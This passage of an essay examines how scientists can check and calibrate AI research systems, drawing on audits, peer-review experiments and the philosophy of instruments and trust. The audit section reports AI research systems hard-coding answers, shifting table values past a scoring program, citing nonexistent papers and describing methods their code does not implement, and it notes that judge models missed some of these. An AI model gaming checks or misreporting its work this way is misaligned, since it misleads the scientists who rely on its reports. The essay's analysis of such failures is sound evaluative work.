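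Most proofs are longer than this, and mathematicians can give the long ones to a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its logical rules. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies Alpöge's function in Isabelle. The entry is dated the day of the announcement and reports that Lean verifications appeared the same day. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, but this is far less work than reading a long proof. If someone left out the word "nonzero", the function that sends every point to (0, 0, 0) would be a counterexample to the formal statement, and Isabelle would correctly accept the proof.

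People can know that a result is true without understanding why. In his post, Tao tries to explain why the function works, but he still lacks a satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI agents in science, the researcher Thang Luong predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

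### From proofs to experiments to data

The view can also work well for hypotheses about the natural world, which have to be checked by experiment. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's system for proposing hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The tests showed which drugs worked in the cells, so Co-Scientist's earlier record was irrelevant.

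But experiments can give wrong answers, so a system's track record still matters. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses from one system, 10 of them true, with an experiment that detects 80% of real effects and gives a false positive for 5% of false hypotheses. The laboratory can expect 8 correct positive results and 4.5 false ones, so about 36% of its positive results will be wrong. If 50 of another system's 100 hypotheses are true, the same experiment should give 40 correct positives and 2.5 false ones, so only about 6% will be wrong. The evidence for a single positive result looks the same in both cases, but the laboratory should trust the first system's positive results much less.

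Supporters can reply that one such experiment was never enough evidence. If the laboratory independently repeats the experiment for every positive result from the first system, the share of positives that are false falls from 36% to about 3%. That is a good answer where experiments are cheap. Mathematicians don't need to repeat the check, because a proof assistant almost never accepts a false proof.

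The view is weakest for data analysis, because the output is itself the evidence. If a system reports that kidney function declined 12% more slowly on a drug, a reader has nothing separate to compare with the 12%. Rerunning the code only repeats the system's choices, and judging those choices means redoing much of the analysis, so the system saves little work. The figure may also be the best of several. If a drug does nothing and a system tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A checker can't find the other 19 analyses from the reported figure, and so needs a record of what the system did.

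### Google's Chain-of-Evidence

Researchers at Google have proposed a standard for such records, called Chain-of-Evidence. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a requirement that a reader be able to follow every claim through recorded steps to its source. A citation must lead to a real paper that matches its description, a number to a recorded output such as a line in an experimental log, and an account of a method to the code that implements it. A conclusion must follow from other claims that have chains of their own. Google's July 2026 blog post about the work, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), divides the principle into completeness, meaning every claim has a chain, and correctness, meaning the chain supports the claim.

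Meng and colleagues built an AI research system, ScientistOne, which records these chains as it works. They also designed an audit for finished papers from any system, with four checks:

- *Score verification* reruns the submitted code and compares the result with the score in the paper, allowing for normal variation between runs.
- *Specification violation* looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by hard-coding the answers. Five language-model judges vote on it.
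- *Reference verification* searches scholarly databases for every entry in the bibliography.
- *Method–code alignment* asks language-model judges whether the method section describes what the code does.

They then audited 75 papers. Five systems, all running on the same Gemini model, had each written three papers on each of five computer engineering problems, such as moving data cheaply across cloud networks.

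| System | Score reproduced | Broke task rules | Phantom references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI) | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne (Google) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

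Meng and colleagues left one problem out of the score check because its scores depend on hardware speed. They also advise against comparing Sakana's system with the others on rule-breaking and method, since it was designed for a different kind of task.

Phantom references, which point to papers that don't exist, made up 21% of DeepScientist's bibliographies, while ScientistOne and Sakana's system had none. ScientistOne and Sakana's system take their references from a scholarly database, whereas DeepScientist and AI-Researcher let the model produce them from memory, so this kind of error seems to depend on how developers build the system. AutoResearchClaw's three phantoms were all the same entry, a real paper under the wrong title, which came from a list supplied with the software. This is probably as close as an AI error gets to a thermometer's constant offset, and anyone who knows about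 it can fix it.

Other failures would have been hard to spot without the code. One manuscript from Sakana's system reported a score of 25.39 from a side experiment, but the submitted code scored 22.79. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1 because the system had replaced the benchmark's measure with its own. The paper was otherwise consistent.

Google's researchers designed the audit, adapted the rival systems to the tasks, and built the system that came out best to meet the same standard. The comparison between systems is therefore weaker evidence than the individual failures. Human reviewers confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but Meng and colleagues did not measure how many failures the checks missed.

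They do report that the audit missed a violation in their own system. On one of the problems, three systems raised their scores by moving values out from under their proper column headings, which the scoring program did not detect. A majority of the five judges objected to AI-Researcher's version, but only two objected to DeepScientist's and one to ScientistOne's, so the audit recorded those two as clean. By the researchers' own account, then, ScientistOne's figure for rule-breaking should be at least 1 of 15.

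Meng and Pfister say in the blog post that rival systems often described sophisticated algorithms, "like 'hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers'", when the code was simple. But in the paper, that phrase comes from ScientistOne's one misaligned manuscript. A reader could find this discrepancy in a minute by checking the paper.

The reference check would not catch this kind of error. It establishes only that a cited paper exists, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a real paper can be cited for a claim it doesn't contain. A chain can also be sound while the claim is false. Of the 639 numerical claims in ScientistOne's papers, 627 matched the log line they cited to within 5%, and most of the 12 mismatches came from mistakes by the checking software. The system therefore copied its numbers faithfully. But if it had run a badly designed experiment, the log would contain a misleading number and the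 paper would repeat it with a sound chain.

### Peer review as a check

Journals and conferences already judge work one paper at a time. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put AI-written papers through that process. Their system, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. The newer of its two versions is the Sakana system that Google audited. With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones.

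One manuscript, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it as planned. The other two manuscripts fell short of the threshold.

This shows that an AI system can write a paper that satisfies reviewers, but it is weak evidence on whether reviewers can tell when such a paper is wrong. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Before submitting, the researchers picked the most promising output at each stage and checked whether the code ran and did what the idea required. They judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

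Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer, which combines five reviews by a language model into one decision. They tested it on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. It accepted 83% of the accepted papers and rejected 55% of the rejected ones. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 69%, and guessing would give about 50%. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%.

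Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at a different conference, NeurIPS, which sent some submissions to two separate committees. Sakana AI concludes from this that its reviewer is "as reliable as human reviewers", but the two make opposite mistakes. A human committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected, and rejected 52% of those the other had accepted. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers and rejected 17% of the accepted ones. If it screened 100 submissions to a conference that would accept 32, it would pass about 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68, so the conference would have rejected more than half of the papers it passed. It would therefore be a poor filter for large numbers of AI-written papers, even though its average score matches that of human reviewers.

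The human figure also shows that two committees often disagree about the same papers, so acceptance is a poor measure of whether a paper's claims are true. A reviewer that matched the committees' decisions perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

### The cost of checking

The main objection to checking every claim is that scientists can't keep up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published in September. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have over-represented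 frequent users of AI.

Checking AI output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. But the average saving was nearly seven hours a week, so someone who spends a quarter of it on checking still saves more than five hours. Most of these scientists therefore have time to read the output. Experiments are the harder constraint. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, checking a model's output in the physical sciences means running the experiment.

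A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, because it could consist of good ideas that nobody would otherwise have had. Codreanu suspects that many of the ideas are worth considering, but told Gamble that the study did not measure their quality. Still, a laboratory with 40 hypotheses and time for five experiments has to choose which to test. To choose well, it needs to know how often the system's proposals turn out to be true and whether the system's highest-ranked proposals do better than the rest. Those are facts about the system, so calibration matters whenever a laboratory can't check every claim.

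Scientists may also not check everything even when they could. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. On average, the academics followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when a task needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so a third is not the share of answers they checked. But nobody has shown that they check nearly all of them, which they would need to do for a system with an unknown error rate to be harmless.

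### What calibrates the checker

Supporters reply that machines can do the checking too. Some checks need no judgement. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes a program that inspects an AI system's scripts, logs and draft report, and blocks the report from release if something is wrong. Its first layer is a set of fixed rules in ordinary code, which run in milliseconds at no cost. The AI system has to register the wording of each claim, the measure and the dataset, and it can't reword the claim after the latest evidence has come in. A person who overrides a failed check has to record a name and a reason. The rules don't prove that the system registered a claim before running the experiment, unless someone saved the register in an outside record at the time.

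Rules like these are easy to trust because anyone can read them, but they aren't enough to judge whether a comparison group makes sense. *VeriLoop* adds a second AI model to do that, which can read the frozen files but can't change them. Google DeepMind's Aletheia similarly pairs a model that writes mathematical proofs with one that checks them and sends back those with flaws. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge. Luong argues that such checks should be combined with formal ones like Lean's, since not all mathematics can yet be put into formal language.

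A model that checks other models makes errors of its own, and adding more judges doesn't necessarily reduce them. In Google's audit, ten judges raised three objections in total to the two cases of the column trick that escaped. If each judge has a 30% chance of spotting such a trick, and the judges err independently, the chance that at least three out of five spot it is only about 16%, which is worse than using one judge. A majority vote helps only when each judge is right more than half of the time. Counting a single objection as a failure would have caught all three systems, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Setting this threshold sensibly requires measuring both how often judges miss a real problem and how often they raise a false alarm.

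The judges' errors may also be correlated, particularly if the judges are copies of one model or learned from much the same text. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same ones. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* includes a mathematical model in which AI is a fast instrument with highly correlated errors. As AI's share of the studies in a field rises, knowledge first improves, because more studies cancel out random noise, and then gets worse as the shared errors dominate. In the model, the best mix always includes some human work, and mature fields, which already have many studies, do best with less AI than young ones. These results come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements, but the same reasoning applies to using one AI model to check another.

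If each claim is checked, the checker therefore needs to be calibrated instead of the system that made the claim, unless the check is as strict as a formal proof. This may still be worthwhile, because a tester can measure a checker's misses and false alarms by planting errors, as Lavinda did. Planting an error in a finished report is much easier than finding a new scientific question whose answer somebody already knows. A laboratory could then use the same checker on the output of several systems, as long as their mistakes resemble the planted ones.

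## The view that AI is neither an instrument nor an expert

Scientists rely on things they can't check for themselves, mostly instruments and other scientists. They treat an AI system as an instrument when they calibrate it, and as an expert when they accept its conclusions because of its good reputation. Some philosophers think both comparisons fail, because the reasons for relying on a thermometer or a colleague don't carry over to a neural network. If they are right, a measured error rate may not be enough to justify reliance on an AI system.

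Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning models are neither instruments nor experts. Deep learning is the method of training large neural networks that also underlies today's language models. Duede accepts that scientists can have good grounds for relying on these networks and asks what those grounds are. The question arises only when scientists take the output itself as a claim about the world. If they can verify the output separately, as mathematicians did with Fable's counterexample, it doesn't matter how the model works.

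### Why a good track record may not be enough

The overall record of deep learning doesn't help scientists decide whether to rely on a particular model, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. They therefore test the model itself, counting its errors on data drawn at random from the same source as its training data but kept out of training. Duede argues that a high score on such a test isn't enough to justify relying on the model.

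One problem is that the same training data can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently in use, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. In a well-known case that Durán recounts, a program that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. If nearly all the test photographs of wolves also contain snow, this program may score as well as one that relies on the animals' features. The difference appears only in photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a wolf in summer.

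Real data also contain more rare cases than a bell curve would. Suppose one patient in ten has an unusual combination of illnesses, and there are 10,000 such combinations, all equally common. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 100 of the combinations and miss the other 9,900.

This argument is weaker than it looks when each answer is simply right or wrong. If the test patients are a random sample of future patients, the measured error rate allows for rare cases in the right proportion. But scientists can learn almost nothing from it about any particular combination, and the mix of cases may be different at the next hospital. Rare cases are a bigger problem when errors vary in size. For some distributions, including the Cauchy distribution that Duede mentions, the average of 1,000 values is no more stable than a single value, so one enormous error can outweigh all the errors found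 in the test.

Users could avoid these problems if they could see which model relied on snow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that matters for judging its results. Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect all its arithmetic, but Duede argues that nobody can translate that arithmetic into a general rule about wolves or patients. Scientists therefore can't discard the bad models among those that score well, or predict where a model will fail.

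### What instruments and experts offer instead

Duede argues that scientists trust many instruments because a physical process connects them to the world. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Users don't have to understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes without knowing how lenses magnify, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH.

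Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. A computer simulation of a double pendulum, for example, approximates solutions to equations using methods that mathematicians have justified and whose limits they know. Nobody can check every step of a long simulation, but a person could in principle do the same calculation by hand and would know the reason for each step.

No physical process ties a trained network's output to the thing it describes in the way that heat ties the mercury in a thermometer to the temperature. The network computes its output by a procedure, but nobody knows which principles that procedure follows or when they hold. The explanation methods Duede reviewed mostly estimated how one output would change if the input changed slightly, and researchers had found some of these methods fragile.

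The comparison with litmus is the least convincing step. The alchemists had no theory, only long experience that litmus changed colour in acids, which is much like a track record. A network that nobody updates is also regular, since it computes the same function every time. The alchemists' advantage was probably that litmus responds to very few properties of a liquid. If most vinegar came in brown bottles, litmus would be unaffected, but a network could learn to rely on that or any similar coincidence in its training data.

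Scientists justify relying on experts differently. Experts normally support their claims with evidence and reasoning, which Duede calls first-order reasons, but those who rely on the claims often don't check these reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and the proof passed peer review. Duede thinks this is reasonable, since people may presume that experts are honest and follow good practice, but only because somebody competent has examined the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, Duede argues, nobody can examine them, so its reputation can't rest on such an examination.

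Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning needs a new kind of justification, and sees the beginnings of one in research in which scientists experiment on the models themselves, as they would on any natural object they didn't understand.

### Does the argument still apply to AI agents?

Duede's November 2022 paper concerns networks that classify or predict. Today's AI research systems also search the literature, write code and explain their conclusions, and these added abilities affect some parts of the paper's argument differently from others.

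The comparison with experts has become more plausible. An agent that reports a slower decline in kidney function can supply the data, code and papers it used, and other scientists can examine them as they would a colleague's. These are first-order reasons for the claim, even if nobody knows how the network arrived at them. But somebody has to examine them, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong, as Google's audit of AI-written papers found.

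The comparison with instruments has improved less because, although an agent can run a standard regression, the network still decides which regression to run and when the evidence is good enough. Liu's agents made that decision themselves and raised false alarms far more often than a conventional test.

The worry about track records has grown because research agents have to handle new kinds of questions and new instructions, while a photograph classifier only has to handle new photographs. Liu found that adding one sentence could change an agent's error rate severalfold.

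### When an instrument learns what to measure

Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science: When Measurement Instruments Learn*, examines how learning changes measurement, without trying to settle what kind of thing an AI system is. A conventional instrument applies a rule that somebody chose in advance and justified with a physical model. Its uncertainty limits what scientists may conclude from a reading, but they know what the instrument is measuring. A learned instrument gets its rule from examples, so the choice of examples, labels and training goal becomes part of the measuring procedure. Žliobaitė argues that uncertainty about these choices helps determine what counts as a measurement at all.

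Suppose a laboratory trains a network to score kidney scarring from 0 to 100, using stained tissue slides that pathologists have already scored. By chance, most of the badly scarred samples came from a hospital that used a darker stain. The network gives a new slide a score of 62, and the laboratory reports "62, give or take 5". Nobody is sure whether the network responds to scarring, the darkness of the stain, or both. If it responds only to the stain, widening the interval wouldn't fix the result, because the laboratory hasn't measured scarring.

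Some familiar safeguards are weaker for AI. Žliobaitė points out that calibration may describe an instrument's behaviour only on data like those used to calibrate it. If two laboratories get different results from nominally the same system, the cause may be a difference in training data or a model update. The people who use such tools often did not build them, as when clinicians adopt a medical imaging program from computer scientists without knowing all its assumptions. Users may then accept or reject a result based on its confidence score alone, much as researchers have misused thresholds for statistical significance.

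Žliobaitė's argument is conceptual and includes no data on how often this happens. Older instruments had a similar problem, since scientists once had to decide which fluid's expansion should define temperature. Žliobaitė agrees that this kind of uncertainty is familiar but says it is now located inside the instrument. A laboratory can investigate it, for example by staining one slice of a tissue light and another dark, then comparing the scores. Tal's account, in which calibration means testing a model of the whole measuring process, would call for the same experiment.

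### Reliance, trust and responsibility

Many philosophers, following Annette Baier, distinguish reliance from trust. People rely on an object, such as a thermometer, when they expect it to work, and if it fails they may be disappointed but not betrayed. They trust a person when they also hold that person responsible, so that carelessness or fraud would be a betrayal.

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) reports that most philosophers who study scientific collaboration think it can't work without trust in this sense. No member of a large team can check everything the others contribute, so each has to believe that the others followed accepted procedures and reported their work honestly. On this view, trusting an instrument means trusting the people responsible for it. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers, and a biologist who doesn't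 understand how a microscope works trusts people who do.

Koskinen argues that AI breaks this chain. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque when human limitations make it impossible for anyone, including experts, to know everything relevant about it. If a network is essentially opaque, even its developers don't fully understand it, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. Scientists can still rely on it, but Koskinen considers that reliance blind.

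Koskinen's example of what can go wrong is a small printed patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. The classifiers tended to report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. Anyone would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but a scientist might miss a subtler error of the same sort. Classification also involves value judgements, such as whether it is worse to miss a sick patient or alarm a healthy one, and Koskinen thinks somebody must be able to answer for those choices.

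Koskinen limits the objection to claims that scientists accept based on the AI's output. She isn't worried about systems that only suggest hypotheses, which scientists then test by other means. Of the four claim types, analyses are therefore the most open to the objection.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replied that Koskinen's standard for responsibility is too strict. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they don't fully understand why the child does things. Likewise, developers can take responsibility for an opaque system if they design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Peters adds that Koskinen's position might let companies escape blame by saying that their products are opaque.

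The example of the child shows that someone can be liable for what they don't understand, but liability doesn't make a claim believable. A parent may pay for a broken window without giving anyone a reason to believe the child's account of how it broke. Koskinen makes a similar distinction in a response that Peters quotes in a second reply. She holds developers morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for their systems, but says they can't vouch for the outputs in the way science requires.

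Peters's better argument is that researchers don't know everything that influences their own judgements, so nobody could trust a scientist if trust required full transparency. Koskinen had already answered that a scientist's justification is public and doesn't depend on what happened in their head. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, points to the plaques on the scan, and mentions her training and accurate record. Software can sometimes point to the evidence for a network's result in a similar way, by highlighting the features that influenced it. Researchers can then hide those features and see whether the network's performance drops. Peters concedes that current methods may fall well short of what is needed, and suggests that trust should come in degrees.

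Another reply, *Of opaque oracles*, published in the journal *Synthese*, uses AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to argue that scientists don't need anyone who understands the whole network. They need compelling evidence that it is reliable in a given context, and researchers they can trust to have tested it properly. This keeps Koskinen's insistence on trustworthy people but changes what those people have to know. It is the most practical answer to her, although it works only in the contexts the tests cover.

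Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, also reserve trust for people and organisations and speak only of relying on AI, so that it stays clear who is responsible. They discuss a less demanding idea of trust, based on commitments. Passengers can trust a pilot who has no particular goodwill towards them, because accepting the job commits the pilot to flying them safely. Similarly, a laboratory's head of data could commit to withdrawing a system if it fails its tests, without understanding how the network works internally.

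### Errors that are rare but serious

The philosopher Juan Durán thinks scientists can justify relying on an opaque system without looking inside it. Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the evidence that counts under this theory: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Because a good test score is only part of this evidence, the theory answers some of Duede's objection.

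Humphreys raised a difficulty for any theory of this kind. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then wrongly identifies an innocent person. The error barely changes its success rate, but Humphreys thought it could be serious enough to stop us from calling the program reliable. He called such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors". In a real example, the Ariane 5 rocket reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but about 37 seconds after launch a number became too large for the software to store, and the rocket destroyed itself.

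Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, agrees that the problem is real but denies that every serious error should end reliance. The response should depend on what went wrong:

- If the error was a random fault, it was bad luck and the assessment can stand. Durán's test is to run the program again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic.
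- If conditions have changed, users should suspend their reliance until the old conditions return or somebody fixes the program. Durán's example is a face-recognition program that worked until people began wearing masks.
- If the evidence of reliability was of the wrong kind, users should replace it. One program supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy, but it had no connection to any theory of what leads people to crime.
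- If nobody thought of the relevant check, the community of users has to find the gap. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

Rerunning the program is a poor way to tell harmless errors from dangerous ones. It can reveal a temporary hardware fault, but a fixed program given the same input will repeat any error built into it, whether that error is a single oddity or one of thousands. Ariane's software would have failed every time it was given that number. Many language models vary their answers at random. If one gives a wrong answer in one run out of three, a second run may well be correct, but a scientist who asks only once has a one-in-three chance of being misled. Testing similar cases to see whether the error also appears there would be more informative.

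### Two systems with 99% accuracy

Suppose two AI systems each answer 10,000 questions about whether two drugs are safe to take together, with 200 questions on each of 50 classes of drug. In every class, the correct answer is "safe" for half of the questions. Each system gets 100 answers wrong. System A makes two errors in each class. System B makes all of its errors on blood thinners, so it gets half of those questions wrong.

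B is more dangerous than A until someone discovers that its errors are all about blood thinners. A doctor who asks ten questions about blood thinners has about a 90% chance of getting ten correct answers from A, but only about a one in a thousand chance from B. A doctor who never asks about blood thinners should prefer B, which makes no other mistakes. Once users know about the flaw, they can exclude blood thinners and have a perfect system for the other 9,800 questions. B is then more useful than A, whose errors could be anywhere and so can't be excluded in the same way.

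The overall error rate doesn't distinguish the two systems, and neither does rerunning the questions, since fixed versions of both would repeat their mistakes. Durán's idea of conditional reliance works better, because it lets users stop relying on B for blood thinners and keep using it for everything else. Whether B's errors are "statistically insignificant" also depends on which answers one counts, since they are 1% of all its answers but 50% of its answers on blood thinners. In Žliobaitė's terms, B may not measure the safety of blood thinners at all, since a coin toss would be right equally often.

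A tester could easily find B's flaw. A random sample of 500 questions would contain about five errors from either system, and all of B's would concern blood thinners. That couldn't happen with A, which makes only two errors about blood thinners in all 10,000 answers. But the tester has to record the drug class and examine each error. If B's mistakes instead concerned drugs that had changed their names, a table of errors by drug class wouldn't reveal the pattern. Duede's concern about opacity applies here, because nobody can find the pattern by reading the network.

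A's scattered errors can also be serious, since one of them might be a fatal combination labeled safe. The only protection is to separately check every answer that could do such harm, however good the overall rate is.

### What to require besides an error rate

Each of these arguments leads to a different requirement, which the table applies to the drug systems.

| Argument | Requirement | Example |
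|---|---|---|
| Duede | Experiments showing what the answers depend on | Change a drug's name but not its chemistry, and see whether the answer changes |
| Žliobaitė | A statement of what the output measures, and within what limits | "Covers interactions seen in trials; not valid for blood thinners" |
| Koskinen | A person who can answer for the system's choices | Someone who can explain why it risks false alarms to avoid missing a danger |
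| *Of opaque oracles* | Trustworthy testers | A published record of who tested which classes, and how |
| Durán | Rules for suspending reliance, and outside scrutiny | Suspension for blood thinners until a retest |
| Schmidt and Blatt | A test of the user and system together | Separate results for pharmacists and patients |

Schmidt and Blatt's requirement follows from their criticism of Durán's theory. A robot's screen may display "door, 100%". An engineer who knows the software will read this with caution, but a newcomer may take it as certain. The same output can lead one person to reliable beliefs and another to unreliable ones. Most users can't assess a system for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent bodies to certify it.

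If Koskinen's requirement means that someone must fully understand the network, no essentially opaque system can meet it, and scientists would have to verify every analysis by other means. A weaker version would require a named person who knows the test results, can explain the value judgements and has the authority to withdraw the system. This version is achievable and close to what Peters asks of developers. But it works only if somebody has measured the system's errors, because otherwise the person responsible knows no more than its users about when it will be wrong.

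## Are there trustworthy test cases for new scientific claims?

Testers need cases with known answers to measure an AI system's errors, but new scientific claims don't have known answers. So testers have to use old or invented claims and assume that the system handles new ones in much the same way. Sceptics reply that old claims mostly test recall of training data, and that invented ones may test a skill that research doesn't need. But physicists once faced a similar problem when they had to calibrate thermometers without a trusted thermometer to compare them with.

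### How thermometers came before their standards

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, lists early proposals for a fixed point, a phenomenon that always happens at the same temperature. They include the first night frost, melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still. Choosing among them was circular, because checking whether a phenomenon always happens at the same temperature seems to require a working thermometer.

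The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary, although it had seemed the safest choice. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that water boiled at 100.000 °C in a metal vessel and 101.232 °C in a glass one. Decades earlier, Jean-André De Luc had spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the purified water boiled at 112.2 °C. Henry Cavendish addressed the problem by putting the thermometer in the steam instead. This worked partly by luck, because steam condenses reliably at its usual temperature only when the air contains dust, as ordinary air does.

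Chang calls the way out of the circle epistemic iteration. People started with the sensation of hot and cold, which is crude but not worthless. They built devices that showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, and trusted them because they mostly agreed with sensation. Then they trusted the devices over sensation where the two conflicted. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, and the device shows that this difference isn't real. Numbered scales and fixed points came only after that.

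According to the NYU notes, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all showed 0 and 100 at the two fixed points, but when the mercury showed 50, the alcohol showed 44 and the water 26. An AI system that does well on very easy and very hard questions could likewise be wrong on questions of medium difficulty.

Something like Chang's iteration could work for AI. Testers would first measure a system's errors on claims that experts consider settled, then investigate cases where a good system and the experts disagree, since sometimes the experts would be wrong. A thermometer maker could repeat a test with boiling water because earlier tests didn't change how water boils, but a scientific question may become useless as a test once its answer enters a model's training data.

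Agreement between systems is a weak substitute for trustworthy test cases. When critics attacked the potter Josiah Wedgwood's method of measuring kiln heat by the shrinkage of clay, the rival methods they preferred were no better established. Chang, quoted by NYU, writes, "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other." Those methods at least relied on different physical principles, such as the expansion of air and the time a hot object took to cool. Two language models trained on much the same text are far less independent.

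### A good result and a good instrument

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. His detector was a large aluminium bar that should vibrate when a wave passed, and he reported about seven signals a day. Six other experiments found none. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins used the dispute to describe what he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists need a good detector to learn whether detectable waves reach the Earth. They know a detector is good if it gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether there are waves to detect.

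Collins thought that no purely scientific criterion could break this circle. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar handout on the chapter, lists the other reasons scientists gave Collins for believing one team over another, including laboratory size, nationality and the experimenter's personality. Feiten points out a gap in the argument, since scientists may use such reasons even when scientific criteria exist.

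The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can test an instrument with a surrogate signal, a known signal that stands in for the unknown one. They come to trust a new spectrometer, for example, when it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, reports that Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them with their own method of analysis, but neither they nor Weber could find such pulses with his. The critics had also exchanged data and programs, and had tried Weber's method on their own data without finding any waves. Weber had admitted a programming error that produced spurious signals, and had reported simultaneous signals in two detectors from data recorded four hours apart.

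Collins accepted that the pulses had helped to end the dispute but denied that they had to end it. *Paper 3*, his short summary of the chapter, says that Weber could have held out longer by denying that an electrical pulse mimics a gravitational wave. One researcher objected that the pulse pushes on one end of the bar while a wave acts on all of it. Franklin, in the encyclopedia entry's notes, calls the case atypical. He says that the surrogate is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that when its adequacy is unclear, physicists work hard to establish it.

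Franklin is more convincing about Weber, whose claim had several independent faults. But Collins is right that a surrogate is useful only to the extent that it resembles what it stands in for, and people who test AI have to argue for that resemblance each time. Lavinda's planted errors in a chemistry report, for instance, are a good surrogate for a student's mistakes but a doubtful one for a flaw in a new kind of experiment.

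Some claims avoid the regress. Collins also studied physicists who struggled to build a type of powerful laser, but nobody argued about whether a finished one worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Whether a drug stops scarring in live cells is almost as clear-cut. There is no such test for the claim that a body of evidence justifies a larger trial, so a score on synthesis depends heavily on how closely the test cases resemble the real ones.

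### When the system has seen the answers

Unlike Weber's bar, which couldn't have stored information about the calibration pulses in advance, an AI system may have test questions or answers in its training data or in the sources it can search. This is called contamination. The system then gets the answer right by recall, so its score overstates how well it would do on a question that nobody has answered.

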